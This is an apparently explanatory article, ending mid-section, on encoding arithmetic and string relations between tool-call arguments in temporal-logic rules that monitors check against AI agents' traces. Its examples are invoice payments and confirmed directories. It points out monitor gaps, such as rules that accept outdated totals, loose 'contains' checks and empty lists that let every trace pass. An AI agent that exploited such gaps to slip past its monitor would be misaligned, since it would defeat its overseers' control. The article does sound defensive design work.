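# Arithmetic and string relations between tool-call arguments in temporal rules for AI agents

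## Tool calls, temporal rules and relations that need computation

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are programs that look up a record, send a payment or write a file. Rules for such agents often concern several calls. An agent may pay an invoice only after someone has approved it, or write files only inside a directory that the user has confirmed. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order in time, suits these rules. A monitor, a program that reads the agent's calls one by one, can then report whether a rule holds. Some rules can be checked using only the order of the calls and whether two arguments are the same. Others also need arithmetic or string operations. For example, checking that a payment equals an invoice total minus a discount requires subtraction.

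### Calls and traces

A tool call has a name, arguments and, once the tool has finished, a result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes a typical format in which a request contains the tool's name and arguments. Each tool has an input schema, a machine-readable description that can give every argument a type such as string, number or boolean. A tool may also publish an output schema, which its results must then fit. The types matter because subtraction makes sense for numbers and "lies inside" makes sense for file paths. If a tool returns a total within a paragraph of free text, a program must extract it before a rule can use it in a calculation.

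An event is one recorded call, and a trace is the ordered record of an agent's events. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for tool-using agents, represents an event as (n, a, r, i), where n is the tool's name, a its arguments, r its result and i the event's position in the trace, counting from zero. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also records some of the tool's internal state just before the call, because a fact such as an order's original payment method may never appear in any argument or result.

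*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each tool call one position in the trace and adds the result at that same position after the tool returns it. A monitor that has to stop a wrong payment before it goes out can therefore read the payment's amount but not its result.

Take an agent that settles invoices. It reads an invoice, puts it to a manager for approval, and pays.

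| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice` | invoice_id = "INV-204" | total = 1,240.00, discount = 186.00 |
| 1 | `approve_invoice` | invoice_id = "INV-204" | approved |
| 2 | `pay` | invoice_id = "INV-204", amount = 1,054.00 | paid |

Another agent writes reports for a user, who first confirms where they may go.

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
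| 0 | `confirm_directory` | path = "/home/ana/reports" | confirmed |
| 1 | `write_file` | path = "/home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt" | written |

Both agents behaved properly, because the payment equals the total minus the discount and the file is in a subfolder of the confirmed directory. A person can easily see these relations, but they are hard to write down in a form that a monitor can check.

### The temporal operators

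Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, extends "and", "or" and "not" with a handful of operators that refer to other positions in a trace. A formula is true or false at a given position, and a trace satisfies a rule when the rule is true at position 0. Agent runs end, so most work on agents uses the version of the logic for finite traces. The definitions below follow *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026), which treats past and future operators together.

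| Operator | Reading | True at position i when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ holds at i and at every later position | G ¬delete_invoice: the agent never deletes an invoice |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at i or at some later position | F pay: a payment happens |
| X φ | next | position i+1 exists and φ holds there | X pay: the very next call is a payment |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds from i up to j−1 | ¬pay U approve_invoice: an approval comes, and no payment precedes it |
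| P φ | once in the past | φ holds at i or at some earlier position | P approve_invoice: an approval has happened |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds at some j ≤ i, and φ holds from j+1 up to i | ¬revoke S approve_invoice: an approval has happened, and no revocation has followed it |

Rules combine these operators. For example, G(pay → P approve_invoice) means that every payment must come after an approval. On the invoice trace, the agent makes no payment at positions 0 and 1, so there is nothing to check there. It pays at position 2, after the approval at position 1, so the rule holds. Replacing P approve_invoice with ¬revoke S approve_invoice makes the rule stricter, because a payment now violates it if the manager has revoked the approval in the meantime.

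Past operators depend only on calls already in the record, so a monitor can evaluate them immediately. For that reason, the monitoring library *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) supports only past operators. AgentLTL, by contrast, has only future operators and expresses "this tool before that one" with ready-made predicates.

A rule with future operators can remain undecided while the agent is still running. If the agent has approved an invoice but not paid it, G(approve_invoice → F pay) does not hold yet, but a later payment would fix this. At the last position of a trace, X φ is false because there is no next position, so logicians also use a weak "next" that is true there.

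### Carrying a value from one call to another

The approval rule above would allow a payment of invoice INV-204 after an approval of INV-203, because it requires only that some approval happened. To prevent this, the rule needs a variable x for the invoice number: for every x, G(pay(x) → P approve_invoice(x)). At position 2, the monitor sets x to "INV-204" and looks back for an approval with the same value.

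Rule languages do this binding in several ways. In AgentLTL, the evaluator extracts a finite list of values from the trace, substitutes each one for the variable, and checks the resulting formulas one at a time. Another device is the freeze quantifier, which stores a value from the current event for use at other events. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes it as a weak form of ordinary quantification ("for all", "there exists") that is strong enough for many monitoring tasks, because a data value often appears only once in an event. A payment, for instance, has one invoice number and one amount. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every step of the trace the same fixed set of numeric variables and writes x' for the next value of x, so that x' > x compares neighbouring steps.

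The languages differ in what a rule can do with a stored value. Reelay's variables hold only strings, and a rule can test them only for equality. Kamath and colleagues name the two values separately and then relate them. Their example rule requires the agent to have opened a file f₂ before it reads file f₁, and ends with the condition f₁ == f₂. Another relation can replace the ==.

Rules about identifiers usually need only equality. The Model Context Protocol has no sessions that tie calls together, so a shopping-cart server returns a `basket_id` from one call and expects it as an argument of the next. The rule "Add items only to a basket that you created" then requires a later argument to equal an earlier result. When two tools name the same thing differently, *MENTOR* (2026), a safeguard for tool-using agents, gives each tool an expression that computes a common key from the call's arguments.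 Each key is computed within a single call, so calls can still be linked by checking that their keys are equal.

### Where equality stops

Such languages can express the rule "Pay only an invoice that the manager approved", but if equality is their only test, they cannot express "Pay the total minus the discount", as a short argument proves.

*LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, a theoretical study of logics that store and compare values, models a trace as a sequence of letters together with a record of which positions carry the same value. The model leaves out the values themselves. The invoice trace has a total of 1,240.00, a discount of 186.00 and a payment of 1,054.00. If the payment were 1,000.00, it would be 54.00 short, but the tools and their order would be the same and the three amounts would still all be different. Any rule built from order and equality alone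 therefore gives the same result for both traces, so it cannot express "pay the total minus the discount". The same limit applies to machines that check traces by storing values in registers and comparing them. *A Robust Class of Data Languages and an Application to Learning* (2014) notes that one broad type, the fresh-register automaton, cannot distinguish two traces that differ only by a permutation of the data values.

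A rule that requires a payment of exactly 1,054.00 would work for this invoice. But a finite rule can name only finitely many amounts, so there is always another invoice whose figures it does not mention, and the same argument applies to that invoice. Naming the amount does work when someone knows the right answer in advance. In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, for example, a program runs each procedure first, and the arguments it computes become literal values that the agent's calls must match. Nobody can compute these values in advance for invoices that have not yet arrived.

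Comparing sizes doesn't make the rule work either, because 1,000.00 and 1,054.00 both lie between the discount and the total. The numeric tests of Xiao and colleagues compare a quantity, such as a running count or an argument's value, with a constant bound. Such a test catches a refund above the bound but misses a wrong refund below it.

The confirmed directory poses the same problem. Neither "/home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt" nor "/etc/passwd" is equal to "/home/ana/reports", so an equality test can't distinguish the harmless write to the first path from the dangerous write to the second.

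A relation between arguments that goes beyond equality in this way, and needs functions or relations with a fixed meaning, is a computed relation.

### Functions, theories and solvers

An interpreted function is a function symbol whose meaning is fixed in advance. The symbol + on whole numbers always means addition, so 186 + 1,054 = 1,240 is true, whereas f(186, 1054) has no value until someone defines f. Strings also have interpreted functions, such as concatenation, which joins "/home/ana" and "/reports" into "/home/ana/reports". The rule language of Kamath and colleagues includes addition, multiplication, concatenation and string length, so it already supports more than equality.

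A theory is a kind of data together with the functions and relations that formulas may use on it. Linear integer arithmetic, for example, has whole numbers with addition and comparison, but no multiplication of one variable by another. TU Graz's lecture notes *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2023) define a theory more formally as a signature, which is a list of permitted symbols, plus axioms that give those symbols their meaning. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) combines theories with temporal operators by replacing the true-or-false propositions of plain temporal logic with formulas of a theory. In this logic, G(x = y + y) means that x is twice y at every step of the trace.

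An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Given a + 186 = 1,240, it returns "satisfiable" and can supply a = 1,054. If the condition a > 1,100 is added, it returns "unsatisfiable". Sometimes a solver cannot determine which result is correct and returns "unknown".

Whether a solver can always reach an answer depends on the theory. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer for every question in it. The standard examples, given in the University of Freiburg lecture slides *satisfiability modulo theory solvers*, are linear integer arithmetic, which is decidable, and integer arithmetic with unrestricted multiplication, which is not. Even in an undecidable class, many individual questions are easy, such as whether x · y = 6 has a solution in whole numbers.

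### Three questions about one rule

People who say that they want to "check" a rule may mean any of three things.

1. Does the relation hold of the values already in the trace?
2. Can any continuation of the trace still satisfy the rule?
3. Can any trace at all satisfy the rule?

Suppose the supplier accepts instalments, and the rule requires every instalment to be greater than zero and the instalments to add up to exactly 1,054.00 at some point. One agent has paid 600.00, and another has paid 600.00 and then 500.00. Neither trace satisfies the rule so far. The first agent can still satisfy it by paying another 454.00. The second is in a state of permanent violation, meaning that no continuation can satisfy the rule, because it has already paid 1,100.00 and every further instalment increases the total.

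In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) give an even smaller example, the rule that a number x always increases and at some point equals 2. The rule can still be met after the values 0 and 1, but not after 0 and 3, because x would have to decrease to reach 2. They call checking the trace so far "mere query answering" and contrast it with reasoning about what may follow. A verdict that accounts for every possible continuation is an early verdict, which the research literature calls "anticipatory".

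Whoever writes a rule can check, before the agent makes any calls, whether any trace can satisfy it. Geatti and colleagues give the formula G(x > 5) ∧ F(x < 0), which no trace can satisfy because it requires x to stay above 5 forever and also to fall below 0. Real contradictions are harder to spot because they tend to come from people adding requirements at different times. For example, one person might require that every payment equal the total minus the discount, another that no payment fall below the total, and a third that every invoice carry a discount and the agent pay at least one invoice. Each requirement looks reasonable alone, but no agent can satisfy all three.

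To check values already in the trace, the monitor subtracts 186.00 from 1,240.00 and compares the result with 1,054.00. Questions about how the trace could continue, or about traces in general, require a search through possible calls and amounts. That search may not be guaranteed to end. *SoK* (2026), a survey of temporal reasoning in intrusion detection, notes that satisfiability is undecidable for temporal logic with quantified data values, although monitoring works for suitable parts of the same logic.

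## Writing a computed relation into a temporal rule

A person told to "pay the total minus the discount" assumes without noticing that this means the current total of this particular invoice. A formula has to specify which invoice and when. Picking out the right earlier call to take the numbers from is harder than writing the subtraction.

### From a sentence to a formula

An atom, the smallest part of a formula, can list the arguments and results that a rule needs. For example, pay(x, a) is true at a position where the agent pays amount a on invoice x. Similarly, read_invoice(x, t, d) is true at a position where the agent reads invoice x and the tool returns total t and discount d.

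Begin with the call that the rule restricts, which here is the payment. The restriction applies to every payment, so the formula starts with G and puts the payment to the left of an arrow:

G(pay → …)

Next, give names to the arguments that matter. The symbol ∀ means "for every":

G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → …)

The payment's own arguments don't include the total or the discount, so the formula has to find them in an earlier event. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and P is the "once in the past" operator:

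G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ∃t ∃d (P read_invoice(x, t, d) ∧ …))

Repeating x ensures that the agent read the same invoice that it is now paying. The arithmetic comes last:

G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ∃t ∃d (P read_invoice(x, t, d) ∧ a = t − d))

In the original invoice trace, the reading at position 0 supplies t = 1,240.00 and d = 186.00, so the payment of 1,054.00 satisfies the rule.

The total and the discount need ∃ rather than ∀. With ∀ ("for every total and discount that the agent has read, the payment equals their difference"), an agent that never read the invoice could pay any amount, because there would be no total or discount to check the payment against. The variables t and d also need to be in the same atom. If they were under two separate P operators, the total could come from one reading and the discount from another.

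The directory rule takes the same steps. The restricted call is write_file(q), the earlier event is confirm_directory(p), and the relation is that q lies inside p. In terms of concatenation, written ·, this means that q consists of p, a slash and some further string s:

inside(q, p) = ∃s (q = p · "/" · s)

For "/home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt" and "/home/ana/reports", s is "2026/q3.txt". Without the slash, the neighbouring folder "/home/ana/reports-old" would also count as inside. Provided that both paths are normalised, the rule is:

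G ∀q (write_file(q) → ∃p (P confirm_directory(p) ∧ inside(q, p)))

### Which total counts

Both formulas have the same flaw. Suppose the supplier corrects the invoice after the manager has approved it, and the agent reads it again.

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_invoice` | invoice_id = "INV-204" | total = 1,240.00, discount = 186.00 |
| 1 | `approve_invoice` | invoice_id = "INV-204" | approved |
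| 2 | `read_invoice` | invoice_id = "INV-204" | total = 1,100.00, discount = 186.00 |
| 3 | `pay` | invoice_id = "INV-204", amount = 1,054.00 | paid |

The agent should have paid 914.00, so it overpaid by 140.00, but the formula still accepts the payment. At position 3, P read_invoice(x, t, d) is true for both the old and the new figures, and ∃ requires only one matching pair. The formula would also accept 914.00, and each further revision adds another acceptable amount. Replacing ∃ with ∀ is worse, because the payment would then have to equal both 1,054.00 and 914.00.

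The repair is the "since" operator, S. It can pick out a reading that no later reading has replaced:

latest(x, t, d) = (¬∃u ∃v read_invoice(x, u, v)) S read_invoice(x, t, d)

In words, the agent read total t and discount d for invoice x, and it has not read that invoice again since. At position 3, the reading at position 0 no longer qualifies, because the agent read the invoice again at position 2. Only t = 1,100.00 and d = 186.00 remain. The corrected rule accepts 914.00 and nothing else:

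G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ∃t ∃d (latest(x, t, d) ∧ a = t − d))

There is also the approval to think about, since the manager approved the invoice when its total was 1,240.00. Whether that approval still counts after a revision is for the company to decide. If it doesn't, the rule can require that the manager gave the approval while the latest figures were the same as they are now:

G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ∃t ∃d (latest(x, t, d) ∧ P(approve_invoice(x) ∧ latest(x, t, d)) ∧ a = t − d))

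Under this version, even a payment of 914.00 at position 3 is a violation, and the manager must approve the invoice again before it can be paid. If the agent rereads the invoice and the figures are the same, the approval remains valid.

The formula would still allow a second payment of 914.00, so the company also needs a rule against paying twice, such as G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ¬X F ∃b pay(x, b)). Also, "latest" means the latest reading in the trace, so if the supplier revises the invoice again and the agent doesn't reread it, the formula can't take the new total into account.

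### When the user withdraws a confirmation

Suppose that Ana confirms "/home/ana/reports", then withdraws the confirmation, and the agent writes a file there anyway. A rule with P accepts the write, because a confirmation did happen once. PyPI's *PyDejaVu*, the documentation of a monitoring library for Python, contains a similar rule that avoids the problem. It allows a write only if the agent opened the file for writing and has not closed it since, in a folder that it created and has not deleted since. The same pattern works here:

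G ∀q (write_file(q) → ∃p ((¬withdraw_directory(p) S confirm_directory(p)) ∧ inside(q, p)))

In the invoice rule, a new total replaces the old one, but here a confirmed directory stays valid after the user confirms another. Copying the "latest" pattern would stop the agent from writing to "/home/ana/reports" as soon as Ana also confirmed "/home/ana/slides".

The formula still has a hole. If Ana confirms "/home/ana" and later withdraws only "/home/ana/reports", the two strings are different, so the confirmation of "/home/ana" remains in force and the agent can go on writing reports. To close the hole, the relation has to go inside the "since":

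G ∀q (write_file(q) → ∃p ((¬∃r (withdraw_directory(r) ∧ inside(q, r))) S (confirm_directory(p) ∧ inside(q, p))))

Now Ana must have confirmed a directory that contains the file and not since withdrawn any directory that contains it. The agent may still write "/home/ana/notes.txt" but not "/home/ana/reports/2026/q3.txt". The monitor has more work to do than under the invoice rule, which needs one subtraction per payment. It must make a string comparison with each relevant confirmation and withdrawal, and it doesn't have q until the agent tries to write.

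### Agent-C's specification language

Real rule languages for agents don't offer all of this notation. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, has five predicates instead of the temporal operators. Here, P and Q are tools, and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on their arguments.

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ₁) | every call to P satisfies φ₁ |
| Exists(P, φ₁) | some call to P satisfies φ₁ |
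| Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | every call to P that satisfies φ₁ comes after some call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | every call to P that satisfies φ₁ comes before some call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | the trace contains a call to P that satisfies φ₁ and, later, a call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |

In Before, After and Seq, φ₂ can relate the arguments of the two calls, and this is where a computed relation goes. The grammar lists five function symbols (`+`, `*`, `strlen`, `concat` and `contains`) and the usual comparisons. It has no minus sign, but a = t − d is the same as a + d = t. If a tool called `record_invoice` took the total and the discount as arguments, the invoice rule would be:

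```
Before(pay(id = x, amount = a), True,
       record_invoice(id = y, total = t, discount = d),
       x == y ∧ a + d == t)
```

The extra tool, `record_invoice`, is needed because a rule can't get the total as a number from the result of `read_invoice`. A rule can refer to that result as output(f), where f names the earlier call, but Agent-C stores each result as a single string, and none of the five functions turns a string into a number. Kamath and colleagues use a similar tool in their experiments, `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace. An ordinary program should fill in the arguments of `record_invoice`, because a language model could copy the total wrongly, and the rule would then check the payment against the wrong number.

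This version has the flaw described above, because Before accepts any earlier call that fits. Agent-C has no "since", and none of its five predicates can express "latest" alone. Forall and Exists concern one call at a time and the other three relate two, but "latest" involves a reading, a possible second reading and the payment. Joining several Seq predicates with "and", as Kamath and colleagues suggest for longer sequences, does not always work. For example, suppose the sequence is read, approve, pay, and the trace is approve, read, pay, approve. The trace contains a reading before an approval, an approval before a payment and a reading before a payment, so all three Seq predicates hold even though no approval came between the reading and the payment.

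Agent-C does offer another way to get the current total. The developers of a tool can write functions that look up facts in the tool's internal state, and a rule calls them through state(). Agent-C runs them just before the proposed call:

```
Before(pay(id = x, amount = a), True,
       approve_invoice(id = y),
       x == y ∧ a == state(amount_due(x)))
```

`amount_due` finds the current figures and does the subtraction. It also works when the supplier revises the invoice and the agent never rereads it, a case that no formula over the trace can handle. But the rule depends on the state not changing between the lookup and the payment, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes it. That assumption is reasonable in a benchmark but doubtful in an accounts department, where a colleague could change the invoice in that interval.

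The directory rule needs a prefix test, which the grammar lacks. Using `contains(q, concat(p, "/"))` instead is too permissive, because `"/backup/home/ana/reports/q3.txt"` also contains `"/home/ana/reports/"`. One fix is to add a character that can't occur in a path, such as the null character on Unix, to the front of both strings, so that the shorter string can match only at the start of the longer one.

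Kamath and colleagues' refund rule uses `contains` loosely as well. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule checks for the gift card with `contains(payment, "gift_card")`, so a gift card that doesn't exist also passes.

### AgentLTL's quantifiers and open predicates

AgentLTL has no arithmetic symbols for rules to use, so the computation goes into ordinary code. An open predicate is a function that a user writes and a formula can call. It receives the trace, the current position and a record of statistics about the run, and it returns true or false. The invoice rule can then be very short:

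G Predicate(pays_latest_amount)

The function behind that name returns true if the current call is not a payment. Otherwise it searches back through the trace for the most recent reading of the same invoice, subtracts the discount and compares the result with the payment. AgentLTL has no past operators, so the function uses a loop in place of "since".

The built-in predicates can't replace this function because Elkoussy and Perez define them over the whole trace, regardless of the current position. For example, Called(pay) is true at position 0 even if the agent doesn't pay until position 3. Only an open predicate can pick out the call at a particular position.

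A user can also write the rule with a quantifier:

∀e ∈ D_pay. correct_amount(e)

D_pay is another piece of code, which collects the payments and their positions from the trace. AgentLTL's quantifiers range only over finite lists such as this list of payments, so the code always works with actual numbers and never has to solve for an unknown.

A statement about every member of one of these lists is true when the list is empty. If someone renames the tool `pay` to `send_payment` and forgets to update D_pay, the list is always empty and every trace passes. Elkoussy and Perez ran into a related problem with a rule requiring that every file or function named in an answer appear in some tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer names nothing, so it satisfies the rule.

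### Computing before the temporal check

Another approach is to finish the computation before evaluating the temporal formula. DejaVu, the monitor introduced by Havelund, Peled and Ulus in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, checks formulas with past operators and variables for data. PyDejaVu adds a phase written in Python before it. *Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* (2026) explains that the work is divided this way because Python can express more, while the temporal formulas are short and efficient to monitor.

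In the Python phase, a function attached to one kind of event, called a handler, can do arithmetic, store values and change the event before passing it on. In an example on PyPI, a program opens a file with a limit of 5 characters and then writes "some text", which has 9. Without handlers, the temporal formula checks only that the file is open and its folder exists, so DejaVu reports no errors. With handlers, Python tracks the remaining space and replaces the text in the write event with true if it fits and false if it doesn't. The formula forbids writes marked false, so DejaVu reports one error.

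For the invoice, the handlers could look like this:

```python
due = {}

@event("read_invoice")
def read_invoice(x, total, discount):
    due[x] = total - discount
    return ["read_invoice", x]

@event("pay")
def pay(x, amount):
    return ["pay", x, amount == due.get(x)]
```

The temporal part then has only to forbid payments marked false and require an approval for the others:

G ∀x (¬pay(x, false) ∧ (pay(x, true) → P approve_invoice(x)))

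Each new reading overwrites the stored amount, so the code uses the latest one. But the formula no longer shows this. If a programmer changed the handler to keep the first amount instead of the last, the formula would look the same and would accept the payment of 1,054.00.

It is possible to move less into the code. Suppose the handler only adds a derived field, a value computed from a single event, to each reading. If this field holds the amount due, and read_invoice(x, b) now means that the agent read invoice x and the amount due was b, the temporal formula can do the rest:

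G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ((¬∃b read_invoice(x, b)) S read_invoice(x, a)))

The formula now needs only equality, and the choice of the latest reading is visible again. This works because the total and the discount arrive in the same event. If the agent had to fetch the discount with a separate call, no event would contain both numbers, and the handler would have to store one of them.

The directory rule can use the same method. For each write, a handler can list every directory above the file: "/home/ana/reports/2026", "/home/ana/reports", "/home/ana", "/home" and "/". The file lies inside a confirmed directory exactly when that directory equals one on the list.

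### Choosing where the computation goes

The computation can therefore go in function symbols in the formula, in a predicate written in ordinary code, or in a program that supplies the computed value before the check. If the code is correct, all three give the same result when the monitor checks a payment the agent has already made. They differ in what an SMT solver can determine about payments the agent hasn't made yet, and in who has to keep the rule correct.

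| | Symbols in the formula | Predicate in code | Derived field or state query |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a solver can analyse | The relation itself, even for unknown amounts | The rest of the formula, with the predicate's result left open | Comparisons with the value, but not how the value arises |
| What users have to trust | The recorded values and the solver | The recorded values and the predicate's code | The program that supplies the value and, for a state query, that the state doesn't change before the call |
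| Who maintains it | The author of the rule | A programmer who works with the author | The tool's developers, or whoever runs the monitor |

The three contradictory payment requirements from the previous section are an example of the top row. When they are written with symbols, the solver checks whether a = t − d, a ≥ t and d > 0 can all hold. It returns "unsatisfiable", so the company learns of the mistake before the agent starts work.

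If the subtraction is inside a predicate called amount_ok, the solver receives only the predicate's name. It can therefore set amount_ok to true for a payment of the full total and return "satisfiable". A derived field has the same effect, because the solver can set the amount due equal to the total. Adding the definition due = t − d to the solver's input lets the solver detect the contradiction again, but the company then has the subtraction in two places and has to keep them consistent.

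State queries in Agent-C have this limitation too. The trace contains the value that a query returned for a past call, but Agent-C's translation into logic doesn't restrict the value for a future call, so the solver can pick any value that makes the rule true.

Code also makes it harder to tell whether a violation is permanent. AgentLTL blocks calls only on the basis of rules that the agent can permanently break. A formula with past operators, such as the invoice rule with "since", is clearly such a rule, because nothing the agent does later changes what came before the payment. But an open predicate receives the whole trace, including calls after the position it is evaluating. It might accept a wrong payment once the agent has obtained a refund, and someone has to read the code to rule this out.

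Maintenance may matter more than analysis in a large system. Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules in real deployments. An accountant, for example, can check `a + d == t` at a glance but may not be able to check a Python function.

Kamath and colleagues show how much can end up outside the formulas. For a simulated shop, they list eleven state queries, each of which returns a string or a true-or-false value. One of them, `items_exchangeable`, computes a relation itself by comparing the number of items a customer returns with the number the customer wants in exchange. Another, `payment_method_works`, returns true if the payment method is "usable". The shop's policy requires a gift card to have enough balance to cover any difference in price, but only the query's code, not the rules, shows whether "usable" includes that comparison.

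## Relations between amounts of money and other numbers

The formula a = t − d works only if the monitor and the payment tool represent numbers in compatible ways. Most software that reads an amount of 19.99 stores a value slightly below it, and this difference can make a correct payment look wrong. The writer of a rule therefore has to choose a kind of number, which also affects what an SMT solver can determine about the rule.

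### Four kinds of number

Whole numbers of the smallest currency unit are usually the best way to represent money. A total of 1,240.00 becomes 124000 cents, and addition, subtraction and comparison are exact. The smallest unit depends on the currency, since the Kuwaiti dinar divides into a thousand parts and the yen is not divided in practice. The rule should also require the invoice and the payment to use the same currency, or an agent could pay the right number in the wrong currency.

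An exact rational is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are whole numbers of any size. Rationals suit quantities that need more precision than whole cents, such as an exchange rate or a price of 0.0035 per page. But a payment has to be in whole cents, so a rule that calculates one with rationals still has to round the result.

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and a scale. The most common format, binary64, has 53 significant binary digits. It covers a wide range, but it can represent a fraction exactly only if the denominator is a power of two, so it stores 0.75 exactly and 0.10 approximately.

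Fixed-width integers are exact until they overflow. A signed 32-bit integer can hold up to 2,147,483,647, or about 21 million dollars in cents, but an intermediate value can overflow even when the final result would fit. To find 15% of 1,500,000.00, a program might first multiply 150,000,000 cents by 15. In Java, the 32-bit product wraps round to −2,044,967,296, and division by 100 then gives a discount of −204,496.72. The agent would pay 1,704,496.72 instead of 1,275,000.00, and a monitor that did the same calculation in 32 bits would approve the payment.

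### How a true equation fails

Tool calls usually carry their arguments as JSON, a text format for data. A JSON number consists of decimal digits, with an optional sign, fraction and exponent. This definition covers only syntax and does not specify what value a program should store (JavaScript Weekly, *What even is a JSON Number?*). The internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), lets software limit the precision of numbers. According to the standard, programs exchange data most reliably if they expect no more precision than binary64 offers.

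Suppose an invoice has a total of 3.30 and a discount of 1.10, and the agent correctly pays 2.20. In binary64, 3.30 − 1.10 gives 2.1999999999999997. The stored value of 2.20 is slightly larger, so the monitor reports a violation.

Rearranging the equation can change the verdict in binary64 arithmetic. For integers and rationals, a = t − d and a + d = t always agree. In binary64, with a total t of 1.00, a discount d of 0.90 and a payment a of 0.10, the second equation is true and the first is false.

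The amounts in invoice INV-204 (1,240, 186 and 1,054) are whole numbers that binary64 stores exactly, so testing a rule with this invoice would not reveal the problem. A programmer who tests only with whole-number amounts may not see the rule fail until the agent is paying real invoices.

The text `19.99` is exact, and the error appears only when a program converts it to binary. Python's JSON library can produce exact decimals with the option `parse_float=Decimal`, and the monitor can turn these into cents. Converting to cents after the binary conversion is risky because 19.99 × 100 is 1998.9999999999998 in binary64, and a program that drops the fraction gets 1998 cents.

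If the tool's developers can change the schema, a better solution is to send cents as a JSON integer. According to Bray, programs that use binary64 agree exactly on integers up to 2⁵³ − 1, which is about 90 trillion dollars when amounts are in cents. Some currencies have much smaller units. One ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, divides into 10¹⁸ units, so the limit is less than a hundredth of an ether. Amounts in such currencies should be sent as strings.

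### When a tolerance is safe

A common fix is to accept any payment that is close enough, by requiring |a − (t − d)| < ε for some small ε. If every amount is a whole number of cents, half a cent (0.005) is a safe value for ε. For amounts below a billion, the binary64 errors add up to less than a millionth, while two different amounts differ by at least 0.01, so the test accepts the correct payment and rejects all others.

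A tolerance of a whole cent accepts some wrong payments as well as errors in the arithmetic. An agent could overpay every invoice by one cent without violating a rule that checks each payment separately. Limiting the total overpayment across many payments requires a different kind of rule. Percentage tolerances can be worse, because they grow with the invoice. A tolerance of 0.1% allows an error of 1.24 on the original invoice and 1,000.00 on an invoice for a million.

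Tolerances also add up along a chain of documents. If the invoice may differ from the order by one cent, and the payment may differ from the invoice by one cent, then the payment may differ from the order by two cents.

A larger tolerance is right when the quantity itself is uncertain, for example because an exchange rate moves between the quote and the payment. The contract should then set the size of the tolerance. If it allows 2% either way, the rule can be written as 98t ≤ 100a ≤ 102t.

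### Rounding a percentage

When the discount is a percentage, the rule must specify how to round it. Fifteen per cent of 19.99 is 2.9985. Rounding half up (to the nearest cent, with ties going up) gives a discount of 3.00 and a payment of 16.99. Truncating (dropping the extra digits) gives a discount of 2.99 and a payment of 17.00. The contract determines which is correct. A rule with a one-cent tolerance would accept both payments, so it would not check which rounding method was used.

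To write half-up rounding without fractions, let t be the total and r the rounded discount, both in cents. The exact discount is 15t/100, and it rounds to r when

r − ½ ≤ 15t/100 < r + ½

Multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives

100r ≤ 15t + 50 < 100r + 100

For t = 1999, the middle term is 29985 + 50 = 30035. The condition holds for r = 300, because 30000 ≤ 30035 < 30100. With r = 299, 30035 would have to be less than 30000, and with r = 301, it would have to be at least 30100. So the discount is 300 cents and the payment is 1699 cents. Exactly one r fits each total, because the ranges for neighbouring values of r meet without overlapping.

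Without the 50, the condition becomes 100r ≤ 15t < 100r + 100, which truncates instead of rounding half up, so t = 1999 gives r = 299. For a rate of p/q with q positive, the condition for rounding half up is 2qr ≤ 2pt + q < 2qr + 2q, so a sales tax of 8.875% needs only larger constants.

If read_invoice(x, t) now means that the agent read total t for invoice x, and latest(x, t) picks out the most recent reading, the whole rule is:

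G ∀x ∀a (pay(x, a) → ∃t ∃r (latest(x, t) ∧ 100r ≤ 15t + 50 ∧ 15t + 50 < 100r + 100 ∧ a = t − r))

The contract has to be precise about how to round ties. A 15% discount on an invoice for 19.90 is exactly 2.985. Half-up rounding gives 2.99, but "banker's rounding", which sends ties to the nearest even digit, gives 2.98. The amount to pay also depends on which number the company rounds. Rounding the discount half up leaves 16.91 to pay, while rounding the payment of 16.915 half up gives 16.92.

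Binary floating point can get ties wrong. Fifteen per cent of 6.70 is exactly 1.005, which rounds up to 1.01. In binary64 the product is slightly less than 1.005, so a correct rounding function returns 1.00. The integer formula avoids this error. Here 15 × 670 + 50 is 10100, so r is 101.

Credit notes, which have negative totals, need a separate test. For a total of −6.70, the formula gives a discount of −1.00 because it rounds ties towards the larger number. `ROUND_HALF_UP` in Python's decimal library rounds ties away from zero and gives −1.01.

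### What a solver can decide

A solver is useful when some of the numbers are still unknown. For example, suppose someone forgets about rounding and requires the payment a to be exactly 85% of the total t, or 100a = 85t. A solver can find the totals for which the agent can make a payment at all.

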